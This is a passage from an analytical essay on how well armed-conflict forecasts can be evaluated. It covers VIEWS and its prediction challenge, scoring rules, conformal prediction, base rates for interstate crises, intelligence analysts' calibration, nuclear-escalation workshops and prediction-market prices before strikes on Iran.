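The models use data on past violence, the economy, climate, geography and political institutions. Past violence is usually the most useful. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, explain that most other data change too slowly to help predict the timing of violence, arrive too late or don't exist for small areas. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) tested a neural network that used only the pattern of past violence in space and time. The network outperformed the 2020 version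 of VIEWS on the main measure for all three types of violence in the comparison.

VIEWS combines the forecasts of several models into one, called an ensemble. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* reports that a combined forecast from an earlier contest was significantly better than the average individual entry. This is an easy test to pass, because with squared errors the average of several forecasts can never do worse than those forecasts do on average. If two models forecast 0 and 100 deaths and 40 people die, their squared errors are 1,600 and 3,600, an average of 2,600. Their average forecast of 50 has a squared error of only 100. A harder test is whether the ensemble beats its best member or a simple rule.

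### From one number to a distribution

Early versions of VIEWS gave the probability that deaths would pass a threshold. Later ones forecast a number of deaths, and the team is now working on full distributions, which give a probability for every possible death toll. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) shows why a single number is not enough. In a slightly altered version of its example, one forecast gives a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120. Another gives a 40% chance of no deaths and a 60% chance of two. Both average 1.2 deaths, but only the first includes the possibility of a catastrophe.

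An average forecast can also be far from every likely outcome. In late 2025 VIEWS forecast 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine during 2026, although UCDP had already recorded 59,600 in 2025. ReliefWeb's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026* (2025), which carries the VIEWS press release, explains that the model allows for the possibility that the war ends. If 56,600 deaths and no deaths were equally likely, for example, the average would be 28,300, which would be wrong by 28,300 in either case.

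The same problem makes some criticism of VIEWS hard to judge. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which presents a rival model called ShapeFinder, uses the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023 as an example of overprediction. VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in 19 cells and ShapeFinder in 8, but only 7 cells had that many. The VIEWS map looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. But suppose each of the 19 cells had a 37% chance of 20 deaths and a 63% chance of none. The correct average would be 7.4 deaths for each cell, and about 7 cells would have more than seven deaths, as happened. A map of averages can't show whether VIEWS overpredicted or correctly reflected uncertainty about which cells would be hit.

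### Tests on later data

VIEWS divides its records into three periods. Researchers fit the models to the earliest, the training period. They use the next, the calibration period, to weight the models and to correct probabilities that are too high or too low. They then score the finished system on the test period, which they did not use to build it. Keeping the periods in chronological order guards against leakage.

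Mittermaier and colleagues, who entered the VIEWS challenge, followed a similar routine. They tuned their models on data up to October 2017 and then forecast each year from 2018 to 2023. Before each test year, they chose between their regional and general models by comparing their results over the previous three years. To forecast 2018, they used only data up to October 2017, because a real forecaster would have to wait for the latest figures.

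Researchers who test a method on past years already know, for example, that Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and they may favour a method that would have coped with it. Forecasting the real future avoids this problem. The challenge required teams to submit forecasts by the end of June 2024 for the twelve months from July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), a paper on one of the entries, describes how the organisers stored the forecasts until the outcomes were known.

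### The 2023/24 prediction challenge

Hegre and colleagues count 13 teams and 24 contributions, though PRIO (2024) counted 23 models when it launched the results page. Seven teams forecast only for countries, four only for grid cells and two for both. David Muchlinski entered with Chandler Thornhill. Other researchers had been unable to reproduce Muchlinski's 2016 result on random forests.

The methods varied widely. The ConflictForecast team gave a random forest the history of violence and 15 topics extracted from a large collection of news. Two teams used transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. PaCE, another team, searched for past episodes whose shape resembled the latest run of deaths. Simon Drauz and Friederike Becker, by contrast, did little more than reuse each country's own past death tolls. (Hegre and colleagues credit them as the first to apply this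 idea in the field.)

Teams submitted each forecast as up to 1,000 draws, each a possible death toll. In a forecast with 1,000 draws, a 5% chance of violence would be 950 zeros and 50 positive numbers.

The main measure was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score from one yes-or-no question to a long series of them: whether nobody died, whether at most one person died, whether at most two died, and so on. Each question is scored by squaring the difference between the forecast's probability of "yes" and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The CRPS is the sum of these squares, and lower is better. For a forecast of a single number, it equals the number of deaths the forecast was wrong by.

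Hegre and colleagues give an example with two forecasts and two months, one peaceful and one with 101 deaths.

| Forecast | Score if 0 die | Score if 101 die | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of 0 deaths, 10% chance of 101 | 1.01 | 81.81 | 41.41 |
| 50% chance of 0 deaths, 50% chance of 120 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The first forecast gives a 90% probability of "yes" to each of the 101 questions from "nobody" to "at most 100". In the peaceful month each answer is yes, so each question adds 0.1², or 0.01, and the total is 1.01. In the violent month each answer is no, so each adds 0.9², or 0.81, for a total of 81.81.

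The cautious second forecast wins in the table because half the months are violent. If only one month in ten were violent, the first forecast would average 9.1 and the second would still average 30. A forecast of zero deaths every month would average 10.1, only slightly worse than a perfectly calibrated forecast, and this gap shrinks as violence becomes rarer. Under 0.4% of the monthly figures for grid cells are above zero, so a forecast based on the exact base rate and the exact size of an attack would improve on forecasting zero everywhere by less than 0.4%.

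The challenge had two secondary measures. A version of the logarithmic score depends on how much probability the forecast gave to the range containing the true death toll, such as 11 to 25. An interval score rewards narrow ranges and penalises those that miss the outcome. A four-member committee, made up of two researchers, a German foreign ministry official and a former UN humanitarian official, was to weigh these results alongside qualities such as originality.

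### The benchmarks and the results

The organisers scored several simple benchmark rules on data from 2018 to 2023. One repeats the latest month's death toll, with some random variation. Another, which they named Conflictology, treats the death tolls of the past twelve months as twelve equally likely outcomes for each coming month. A third draws at random from twenty years of death tolls around the world.

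| Benchmark | Average CRPS, countries | Average CRPS, grid cells |
|---|---|---|
| Zero deaths everywhere | 56.84 | 0.45 |
| Latest month's deaths | 158.16 | 2.15 |
| Conflictology | 49.36 | 0.51 |
| Conflictology with neighbouring cells | – | 0.45 |
| Random past death tolls | 56.17 | 0.45 |

Repeating the latest month scored badly overall because of a single year. In 2023 its country error was 679, compared with 54 for "zero everywhere". Without 2023, it would have averaged 54.0, beating the 57.5 for "zero everywhere". Hegre and colleagues attribute the rule's poor results from 2021 to 2023 to new wars. New wars can't explain the 2023 result, because deaths averaged only 54 per country-month, and an error of 679 can come only from forecasting far too many. The most likely cause is Ethiopia, where a ceasefire ended the very deadly war in Tigray just after the last month of data, October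 2022. The rule then repeated October's deaths for all of 2023.

Conflictology, a rule that anyone could apply with a spreadsheet, was much the strongest benchmark at the country level. When PRIO published interim standings for the forecasts of the real future in February 2025, it was also ahead of every team's entry for both countries and grid cells. Next in the country contest were David Randahl and Johan Vegelius, whose model estimates how countries move between states such as peace and war, and Patrick Brandt, who used a Bayesian statistical model. Mittermaier and colleagues were next in the grid contest.

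The organisers had added Conflictology after the challenge began, so they did not formally judge the teams against it. Several months also remained to be scored. Mittermaier and colleagues report that their models ranked first among all contributions for grid cells in the VIEWS team's evaluation of the real-future forecasts. Conflictology was a benchmark, not a contribution, so this ranking does not by itself show that their models beat it.

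On the earlier test years, their main model did beat the benchmarks on CRPS. It averaged 0.436 over 2018 to 2023, about 3% better than both "zero everywhere" and Conflictology with neighbouring cells. They found in simulations that differences this small can reflect sizable improvements, because nearly all cells are peaceful and any sensible method gets those right. That is a fair point, and the model's advantage was clearer in countries and years with some violence.

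Their comparison on the logarithmic score is less fair. Their main model scored 0.068 for 2018, far better than Conflictology's 0.859, but most of that gap comes from the number of draws in each forecast. The formula adds one imaginary draw to each of eleven ranges so that no penalty is infinite. This hardly matters with 1,000 real draws, but Conflictology has only twelve. Even if all twelve are zero and nobody dies, it scores 0.82, compared with 0.014 for a forecast of 1,000 zeros. The organisers' rules called for expanding short forecasts to 1,000 draws before scoring, and the organisers' table gives Conflictology 0.08 for 2018, so the main model still scores better, but only narrowly.

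### New wars and continuing ones

Conflictology can never warn of a new war, because it gives a country with no conflict deaths in the past twelve months a 0% chance of any in the next twelve. It still led the interim standings, which shows how little the overall score depends on forecasting new wars.

Most of the score comes from a few very violent places. In the year to July 2025, 77 countries had at least one conflict death, according to *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), but Ukraine had 57,166, more than three times as many as any other. Hegre and colleagues found that nine of the ten largest monthly errors of the "zero everywhere" forecast were in Ethiopia or Ukraine. Mittermaier and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99998 between their model's yearly CRPS and the number of people killed that year. A system's score can therefore improve from one year to the next simply because fewer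 people died.

The claim that VIEWS identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024, and six in 2023, needs a similar check. Wars usually continue from one year to the next, so a list of the previous year's ten deadliest countries might have done as well. ReliefWeb's press release presents the result as a strong record, but without that comparison it is hard to tell how much VIEWS adds.

Mittermaier and colleagues' model could roughly locate a war, but could not predict which grid cell the violence would reach or when. In one cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, over 99% of the model's draws were zero, but a significant number of people died. Its false alarms tended to occur in cells close to active fighting. In the earlier VIEWS contest, most entries did worse on common measures than a forecast of no change, and sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in previously peaceful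 places.

Soltani, Springman and Wibbels (2025), in *New Approaches to Forecasting Civil Violence and Geopolitical Crises*, tested forecasts of onsets only. Their model used monthly data on events such as arrests, purges and declarations of martial law, taken from news in more than 60 countries. They first tested it on the second half of 2023, as many researchers would, and then over a much longer period, each time training it only on earlier data.

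| Test | Onsets | AUC | Area under the precision-recall curve | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2023, three months ahead | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Repeated tests, three months ahead | 67 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Repeated tests, six months ahead | 64 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The perfect result came from a single onset, in Mali in September 2023, which the model had ranked above every peaceful case. Over 67 onsets the AUC fell to 0.68, close to the 0.65 of the Fearon and Laitin model. The precision-recall figure, which is roughly the share of alarms that are real, averaged over all thresholds, was 0.03, so about 97 alarms in 100 would be false. The model still has some skill, since onsets make up about 1% of the cases and guessing would give about 0.01.

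Its probabilities are much worse than its ranking. A constant forecast of 1% would have had a Brier score of about 0.01, and the model's was 0.07. By Murphy's decomposition, at least 0.06 of the model's score must be miscalibration, which means a typical gap of about 25 percentage points between the stated probability and the observed frequency. With so few onsets, nearly all of that error must have come from forecasts that were too high. The first test showed signs of the same problem despite its perfect AUC. With one onset in roughly 370 country-months, a constant forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.003, far better than the model's 0.02.

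### How many onsets it takes to check a 5% forecast

Suppose a foreign ministry wants to know whether new wars follow 5% of the forecasts that give a 5% probability. The three-month tests by Soltani and colleagues covered about nine and a half years and included 67 onsets. If a perfectly calibrated model had forecast about 5% before seven of these, it would have made about 140 such forecasts in all, since 7 is 5% of 140.

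Seven onsets in 140 forecasts is a rate of 5%, but this result is compatible with any true rate from about 2% to 10%, so it doesn't confirm that the forecasts were well calibrated. Under the cost-loss rule, a ministry that should evacuate at 5% should stay at 2% and would be well past its threshold at 10%. The record is too small to show which of these rates is closer to the true one.

To narrow the range to between 4% and 6%, the ministry would need about 1,800 forecasts of 5% and 91 onsets among them, more than the whole test contained. At a rate of seven onsets every nine and a half years, collecting 91 would take over 120 years. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it treats every onset as independent, and wars in neighbouring countries often have a common cause. Forecasts for one country are far too few to be a useful check. If a perfectly calibrated model forecast 5% every month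 for a year, there would still be a 54% chance of no onset.

Continuing wars provide far more data than new ones, so developers can check calibration much better where violence is already under way. They may offer the calibration diagram for these cases as evidence for the whole system. A ministry should ask for a separate diagram that excludes every country with recent fighting and shows the number of onsets beside each point.

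### What reviews have found

Such evidence is often hard to get. Rød, Gåsste and Hegre (2024), in *A review and comparison of conflict early warning systems*, compared several systems and called for better access to their data and code. Hegre leads VIEWS, so he was not reviewing the field as an outsider. VIEWS does provide better access than most systems, and its challenge team published its data, its code and all the forecasts.

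Rød and colleagues also found that the systems differed considerably in their main parameters but largely agreed on which countries were at highest risk. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it may appear, because the systems draw heavily on the same record of past violence and are therefore likely to make the same errors. If three systems all rank Sudan highest, for example, that may only reflect the war already recorded in their shared data.

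In *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict*, Randahl, Williams and Hegre (2025) point out that most conflict forecasters judge their models by overall error and give no measure of uncertainty for individual forecasts. They also warn that predicted probabilities that deaths will pass a threshold are not necessarily well calibrated.

### Conformal prediction

Randahl and colleagues propose a remedy called conformal prediction, which puts a range around any model's forecast. In the simplest version, the researcher sets aside past cases that the model has not seen and measures how far its forecast was from the outcome in each. She then finds the error that 90% of the cases stayed within, and adds it to and subtracts it from each new forecast. If that error is 30 deaths, a forecast of 50 becomes a range of 20 to 80.

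This guarantees mathematically that at least 90% of new outcomes will fall inside their ranges, provided that the new cases are exchangeable with the old ones. Exchangeable means that shuffling old and new cases together would not change their statistical pattern. The guarantee holds however poor the model is, but a bad model's ranges will be very wide.

The guarantee applies only on average across all country-months, and Hegre and colleagues report that 87% of these have no deaths. Suppose that 870 of 1,000 country-months are peaceful, and that the forecast is within two deaths of the actual number in all the peaceful months and in 30 of the 130 violent ones. A range of plus or minus two deaths then covers 900 months, exactly the guaranteed 90%, but only 23% of the violent months.

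Randahl and colleagues therefore apply the method separately to ranges of death tolls, or bins, such as 1 to 10 deaths or over 100. For each bin, they use only the past errors from months in that bin, and then combine the resulting prediction ranges. In simulations and on VIEWS data, the binned method came close to the promised coverage in every bin, while the standard method covered too many of some outcomes and too few of others.

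The drawback is wider ranges, and using more bins widens them further. A bin with few past cases gives an unreliable range. The range can also have a gap, such as "0 to 3 deaths, or 200 to 900". Filling the gap would make the range easier to read but less precise.

Another limitation matters more for warnings. Coverage within a bin resembles a hit rate. Of the months in which over 100 people died, 90% had a range that included the actual death toll. Coverage does not measure how often a range that includes 100 deaths is followed by 100 deaths. A system could reach 90% coverage by giving nearly every fragile country a range that extends into the hundreds. An official who sees "0 to 900" doesn't know whether the chance of 900 deaths is 5% or 0.05%.

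Exchangeability is also doubtful when the world becomes more violent. Deaths from state-based conflict had risen fourfold since 2020 by the time Hegre and colleagues wrote. Prediction ranges based on errors from 2018 to 2020 could easily have failed in 2022, when people needed them.

### What governments and aid agencies do with the forecasts

Hegre and colleagues report that governments and bodies such as the UN include VIEWS forecasts in the "dashboards" their staff consult. They think the forecasts may prompt efforts to prevent violence but, more realistically, may help agencies prepare for its effects. The German foreign ministry paid for the prediction challenge, and the British foreign office has also funded VIEWS. The European Union has its own statistical index, the Global Conflict Risk Index, which helps its officials choose which countries experts should study more closely.

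In all of these uses, people decide where to look first, which is the best defence of a poorly calibrated system. A ministry with ten analysts will assign them somewhere, so it mainly needs the countries in the right order.

Even the weak ranking in the onset tests could help. If the model's scores for peaceful cases and for onsets follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.68 means that watching the top tenth of countries would catch about 27% of new wars, compared with 10% for a tenth picked at random. This would take only some reading, but almost three-quarters of new wars would still start elsewhere. The list has to exclude countries already at war, because they would otherwise fill it and analysts would learn nothing about where new wars might start.

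The defence fails when a decision, such as whether to evacuate, depends on the size of the number. A finance ministry also can't use a ranking to judge whether the year as a whole is dangerous enough to justify a larger emergency fund.

Calibration can matter even for assigning analysts, because some wars would do more harm than others. Suppose a model gives country A a 20% chance of war and country B 10%, and a war in B would be three times as harmful. Multiplying probability by relative harm gives A a score of 20 and B a score of 30, so B gets priority. If the true chances are 4% and 1%, the scores are 4 and 3, and A should get priority. Analysts would then be assigned to the wrong country even though the model correctly ranked war as more likely in A.

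## Probabilities of war in a crisis between states

Wars between states are rarer than civil wars, and they usually begin during a crisis, when troops move and leaders issue threats. In such a crisis, a government's estimate of the likelihood of war will depend heavily on which past situations it treats as comparable.

### Choosing the reference class

The widest reference class is every pair of countries in every year. With about 195 countries there are 18,915 pairs, so if one pair went to war each year, the base rate would be about 1 in 19,000. Anyone who starts from a number this low will dismiss nearly every warning. Rao (2026), in *Revenge of the Experts*, calls this kind of figure almost useless because most pairs have no dispute that could lead to war, but notes that most published statistical models of conflict cover every pair.

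Rao, a researcher at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, starts instead from the crises recorded by the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project. The project defines a state as being in crisis when its leaders perceive a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a high probability of fighting. About a quarter of the crises since 1945 involved no violence, about a third involved minor clashes, about a quarter involved serious clashes and 17% involved full-scale war.

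The 17% is over 3,000 times the rate for all pairs, but the two figures cover different periods. The rate for all pairs is the chance of war in a year, while the 17% is the chance of war at some point in a crisis, which may last days or years. To estimate the probability for the next 30 days, a government also needs to know how soon wars tend to start after a crisis begins.

Rao also gives separate rates for different kinds of crisis. The right-hand column of the table shows the effect of one more piece of evidence that is twice as likely in a crisis that escalates as in one that does not.

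| Post-1945 crises | Reached serious clashes or full-scale war | After the further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| All | about 42% | 59% |
| Began with direct or indirect violence | 61% | 76% |
| Began with a non-violent military move | 19% | 32% |
| Began with a verbal, political or economic act | 23% | 37% |
| Leaders saw an existential threat | 69% | 82% |
| Leaders saw lower stakes | 37% | 54% |

Suppose a country mobilises, and its neighbour then learns that the country has moved blood supplies to field hospitals near the border. If this evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2, it doubles the odds of war from 0.235 to 0.469, raising the probability from 19% to 32%.

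The likelihood ratio of 2 has to come from comparing mobilisations that escalated with those that did not. A comparison with peacetime would count the mobilisation twice, because the 19% already takes it into account. Field hospitals might receive blood a hundred times as often during a mobilisation as in peacetime, which would wrongly give a ratio of 100.

Now suppose the neighbour's leaders think their country's existence is at stake. The crisis then also belongs to the class with a 69% escalation rate, and the evidence about blood supplies would raise that probability to 82%. Rao gives no rate for crises with both features. The odds of escalation are about 3.1 times as high in existential crises as in all crises, so one way to estimate the combined rate is to multiply the odds of 0.235 by 3.1. This gives odds of about 0.73, or a starting probability of 42%, which the evidence about blood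 supplies raises to 59%.

That calculation treats the stakes and the opening move as independent evidence, but they probably aren't, because leaders are more likely to fear for their country's existence when somebody has already attacked it. The best estimate therefore probably lies between 32% and 59%. Two analysts could agree on every fact and still differ by that much, so they should report the range and the reference classes behind it.

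### What the crisis records count

The 61% probably overstates the chance that a border clash will grow into something worse. In the project's codebook, *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld 2003), the "violent act" that can begin a crisis may be anything from a border clash to a large-scale attack or war. The 61% therefore includes crises that began with an invasion and so had already escalated on their first day.

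The dataset also includes crises within wars already under way, such as South Vietnam's in 1972, when it learned that the United States might leave the Vietnam War. Brecher and Wilkenfeld mark such cases and record whether violence came before, at or after the start of each crisis, so an analyst can exclude the cases that don't fit. Rao does not say whether he excluded them. Suppose that 17 of 100 crises involved full-scale war, but 5 of those 17 took place within an existing war and another 5 began with the outbreak of one. The chance that a crisis would turn peace into war would then be 7 in 90, or about 8% rather than 17%.

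The 19% figure avoids most of this problem because a mobilisation is not itself violent, but it covers serious clashes as well as full-scale war. About 40% of all crises that escalated reached full-scale war. If the same proportion applies to crises that began with a military move, their chance of full-scale war is about 8%, and taking the blood supplies into account would raise it to 14%. Definitions of war also differ. Correlates of War, another long-running project, requires 1,000 battle-related deaths, while the ICB codebook illustrates its categories with examples.

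Rao calls the opening move an important clue. This is reasonable when comparing violent with non-violent openings, but the gap between 19% and 23% may be due to chance. If 60 crises began with a non-violent military move, for example, an observed rate of 19% would be compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 31%.

### How disputes enter the dataset

Brecher and Wilkenfeld's coders used diaries, memoirs and speeches to establish when leaders first perceived a crisis. Confrontations that ended in war probably left more of this evidence than those that subsided, so their dataset may contain too few of the latter. The International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16*, which covers 512 crises from 1918 to 2021, links to a separate dataset of "near crises" that did not qualify as crises.

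Leaving out harmless cases can make escalation look much more likely than it is. Suppose the main dataset contains 100 crises that began with mobilisation, and 19 of them escalated. If coders left out another 100 similar mobilisations because the leaders did not expect fighting, and none of those escalated, the rate across all 200 is 9.5%. The blood supplies would then raise the probability to only 17%.

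Rao regards the strict entry conditions as an advantage because they exclude everyday hostility between states. They help if an analyst applies the same conditions to the dispute at hand, but that is hard to do in real time, without the memoirs. An analyst who treats every troop movement as a crisis will start from too high a probability.

### The reported forecast of Russia's invasion of Ukraine

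One company's reported forecast was far above the historical rate of war after a military build-up. In *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*, Bajak (2024) writes that Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley contractor, used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine with 80% certainty four months ahead. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, so the forecast would date from late October 2021. Rhombus made it for a US government client that the article does not name. The company's system uses more than 5,000 streams of open data, including news and satellite images.

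The claim may be true, but the 80% is hard to interpret because the article doesn't define the event or give a deadline for it. The article also doesn't specify whether the system gave 80% once or for weeks.

Even a fully specified success would be weak evidence. Suppose that events Rhombus rates at 80% really happen either 80% or 20% of the time. A success is four times as likely if the true rate is 80%, so a buyer who thought there was a 10% chance of that rate should raise that chance to about 31%. This assumes that someone chose the forecast for scrutiny before the outcome was known. If Rhombus had made ten such forecasts and publicised only a success, the evidence would be almost worthless, because even a system with a true rate of 20% has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten.

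A buyer would need a log of every alert, with the event, deadline, probability and date of issue, kept by somebody outside the company. The log would also have to list attacks for which the system gave no alert. For Ukraine, an obvious check is the probability the system gave in spring 2021, when Russia massed troops near the border and then withdrew some of them. If it gave 80% then too, it may have been detecting build-ups without being able to tell which would lead to war. Rhombus says it also warns customers of North Korean missile launches, which are frequent enough that a log of those warnings would be a much better test of calibration than a single invasion.

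The 80% also needs to be compared with other forecasts made on the same date for the same event and deadline. If public forecasters gave 10% in late October 2021, their Brier score for the invasion was 0.81, against 0.04 for Rhombus, and the system's forecast added information that theirs lacked. If they gave 70%, their score was 0.09 and the system added little. Bajak reports no such comparison. Forecasts from February 2022 would not be a fair comparison, because by then the US government was publicly warning of an attack.

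### How well people forecast

Researchers have published much fuller records for human forecasters. In the 2010s, a research agency of the US intelligence community funded a forecasting tournament that included a university team called the Good Judgment Project. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* examines over 150,000 of the team's forecasts, made by 743 people on 199 events over two years. The better forecasters tended to stay better, and training in probability and working in teams were both associated with higher accuracy. Participants' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3%, and training and teamwork together reduced the gap to 1%.

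This is good evidence that people can learn to give calibrated probabilities for political events. It is weaker evidence about war, because the 150,000 forecasts covered only 199 events, about 750 per event, so they are not 150,000 separate tests. Someone could also have a good overall record from forecasting elections and treaties while being badly calibrated on invasions.

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, collected 1,514 forecasts with numerical probabilities from reports that a Canadian intelligence unit wrote between 2005 and 2011, and had experts determine what happened. The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their AUC was 0.94. Their Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for a constant forecast of the base rate.

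The analysts' main fault was underconfidence: their probabilities were too close to 50%. They were more underconfident on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes had left out forecasts with ambiguous outcomes and those with vague wording such as "could". The Brier score rose to only 0.090 when they put the ambiguous outcomes back in, and to only 0.097 when they put the vague forecasts back in and scored them as 50%. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up, again found very good calibration and some underconfidence in 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely". It found no sign that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy.

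But the events in the 2014 study were not rare. A constant forecast scores 0.240 only when the base rate is 40% or 60%, so the study shows much more about ordinary political questions than about events with a 1% chance. The unit's scale also had nothing between zero and 1 in 10, so analysts who thought the chance of war was 1% had to either call it impossible or overstate it tenfold.

Mandel and Barnes tried to correct the forecasts' underconfidence by making each probability more extreme, which cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. This correction would be dangerous for rare threats because it changes every 10% to zero. One of the forecasts gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. A ministry with an evacuation threshold of 5% should act on that forecast,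 but would not act if the forecast were corrected to zero.

### Nuclear escalation

Forecasters of nuclear war have almost no outcomes to learn from. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) describes eight forecasters with excellent records who, in March 2022, estimated the chance of dying in a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the following month. Their answers ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion. No explosion occurred, but that outcome was at least 99.98% likely on either estimate, so it provides almost no evidence about which was right.

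Kwong and colleagues ran three workshops in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, with 36 forecasters, nuclear specialists, country experts and others. Each workshop considered four invented crises, set in 2029, between the United States and either North Korea, Russia or China. Every crisis began with 25 deaths and could escalate through five further stages:

1. another 100 deaths
2. a nuclear alert by the adversary
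3. nuclear use by the adversary in the region
4. nuclear use by the United States
5. nuclear use against an American state.

Participants estimated the chance of moving from each stage to the next and could add routes that skipped stages.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps magnifies disagreement. If one person gives each of the five steps a 10% chance and another gives each 1%, their estimates for the final stage are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 billion. In one of the China scenarios, participants' estimates for the final stage differed by a factor of about 10²⁰. Kwong and colleagues rightly warn against reading much into differences between extremely small numbers, but their participants also disagreed about how a war would escalate. On average, participants gave a 70% to 75% probability to their favoured route to the final stage, but between them they favoured five to eight different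 routes in each scenario. Participants' expertise was unrelated to how likely they thought escalation was.

Such estimates can still influence governments. Kwong and colleagues cite the journalist Bob Woodward's account of an American intelligence assessment from autumn 2022. It gave a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson, and it apparently prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow against using them. Russian troops withdrew from the city that November without being encircled, so nobody can score the 50% estimate. The assessment may have been reasonable and the warnings necessary, but policymakers should not treat the figure as if it came from a forecaster with a record on such events.

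The workshops were more useful for comparing ways to reduce the danger. The participants' estimates implied that if the adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40% to 45% chance it would do so before another 100 people had died. Kwong and colleagues therefore suggest paying more attention to preventing early alerts. States have put their nuclear forces on alert several times, so analysts have at least some history to study.

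### Prediction markets

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. A contract that pays $1 and costs 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. An article in a US Army intelligence bulletin proposed using prices on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, as leading indicators of security threats.

In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) studied prediction-market prices before 208 unscheduled geopolitical events that happened. They count an event as correctly predicted if the price of its most heavily traded contract was at least 50%. One day before the first public report, prices met this threshold for 56% of the events that had a contract trading, compared with 100% of 51 scheduled central-bank decisions. The median price a day ahead was 97% for talks and meetings and 32% for military strikes. Their data begin in November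 2022, so they don't show how traders priced Russia's invasion of Ukraine earlier that year.

These results show that the market often fails to give a strong warning, but they don't show that its prices are badly calibrated. If strikes occurred in 30 of 100 crises and the market put the chance of a strike at 30% in each crisis, its prices would be perfectly calibrated, yet by this measure it would have predicted none of the strikes. To judge calibration, analysts also need to include the cases in which no strike occurred.

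Another test by Fan and colleagues does include them. They grouped contracts on the same question with different deadlines and compared their prices on 12,573 occasions. An event followed within seven days on 3.9% of those occasions. The usual seven-day warning, the price of a single contract that expires at least a week later, had a Brier score of 0.062, worse than the 0.038 that a constant forecast of 3.9% would have scored. Using the prices for all the deadlines together scored 0.033, modestly better than the constant forecast.

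The American strike on Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how the method works. A week earlier, traders gave a strike a 20% chance by 28 February and a 63% chance by 31 March, so the chance of no strike was 80% by the earlier date and 37% by the later one. If the daily risk was constant between the two dates, the chance of no strike by 7 March was 0.80 × (0.37 / 0.80)^(7/31), or 67%. That implies a 33% chance of a strike within two weeks, but someone who looked only at the March contract would have seen 63%.

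According to Fan and colleagues, only about an eighth of the information in the prices concerned when an event would happen. On 14 January, the contract for a strike on Iran by the end of that month had reached 78%, but no strike came by then. The day before the actual strike, the contract for 28 February was at 7%.

No simple correction will fix the prices. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that political prices on Polymarket and Kalshi, a rival market, are often too close to 50%, much like the Canadian analysts' forecasts. But when Fan and colleagues' combined reading gave an event a 50% or higher chance of happening within a week, it happened only 44.5% of the time. Moving those prices further from 50% would have made the forecasts worse.

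### Thin trading and insiders

A market with few traders is easier to manipulate. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) describes the planned Policy Analysis Market, which its sponsors cancelled in 2003, partly because of fears that terrorists would trade in it to distract attention from their real targets. The economist Joseph Stiglitz warned at the time that such a market could give "a false sense of security or an equally false sense of alarm".

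Quartz reports that people traded over $529 million on prediction market contracts about the timing of American strikes on Iran and the fate of its supreme leader. But Fan and colleagues found no sign that contracts with more trading warned of events earlier. For 76 of the 208 events, the most heavily traded contract opened less than a week before the event, so it could not have given a week's warning. Volume is also a poor measure of how many people hold an opinion, because it includes wash trades, in which accounts trade back and forth without really changing their positions. Fan and colleagues classed 13.8% of the shares traded in the markets they studied as wash trades.

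Traders with secret information can make a price more accurate, though perhaps too late to be useful. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (2026) describes six new accounts that together earned about $1.2 million by buying the 28 February contract in the hours before the strike on Iran. In the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information*, prosecutors allege that a soldier made over $400,000 by using secrets about the timing of the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026) reports that the case brought the US commodities regulator's first insider-trading charges over event contracts.

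Fan and colleagues tested whether such trades could help others forecast. They added recent net purchases by new accounts, large accounts and accounts with a record of good timing to a forecast based on current prices. For events within three days, the AUC fell slightly, from 0.935 to 0.923. A few traders may well have known about particular operations, but following these groups of accounts would not have helped an outsider predict when the next event would come.

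Copying suspected insiders could also create false alarms. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) describes automated programs that scan for signs of insider trading and prompt their users to make the same trades. If fifty accounts copy one suspicious trade, their purchases add no independent evidence. Someone who wanted to cause alarm could trade like an insider so that the programs would prompt others to follow.

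An interviewee who had studied suspicious accounts told ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, that civilians checked Polymarket prices during the strikes on Iran to decide whether to spend the night in bunkers. By the cost-loss rule, a low price is a poor reason to stay at home, because a night in a shelter is a small burden. A family also needs to know the danger to its own street, but a contract on whether the United States will strike Iran gives only the chance of a strike somewhere in the country.

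## Sudden jumps in a probability and how to test them

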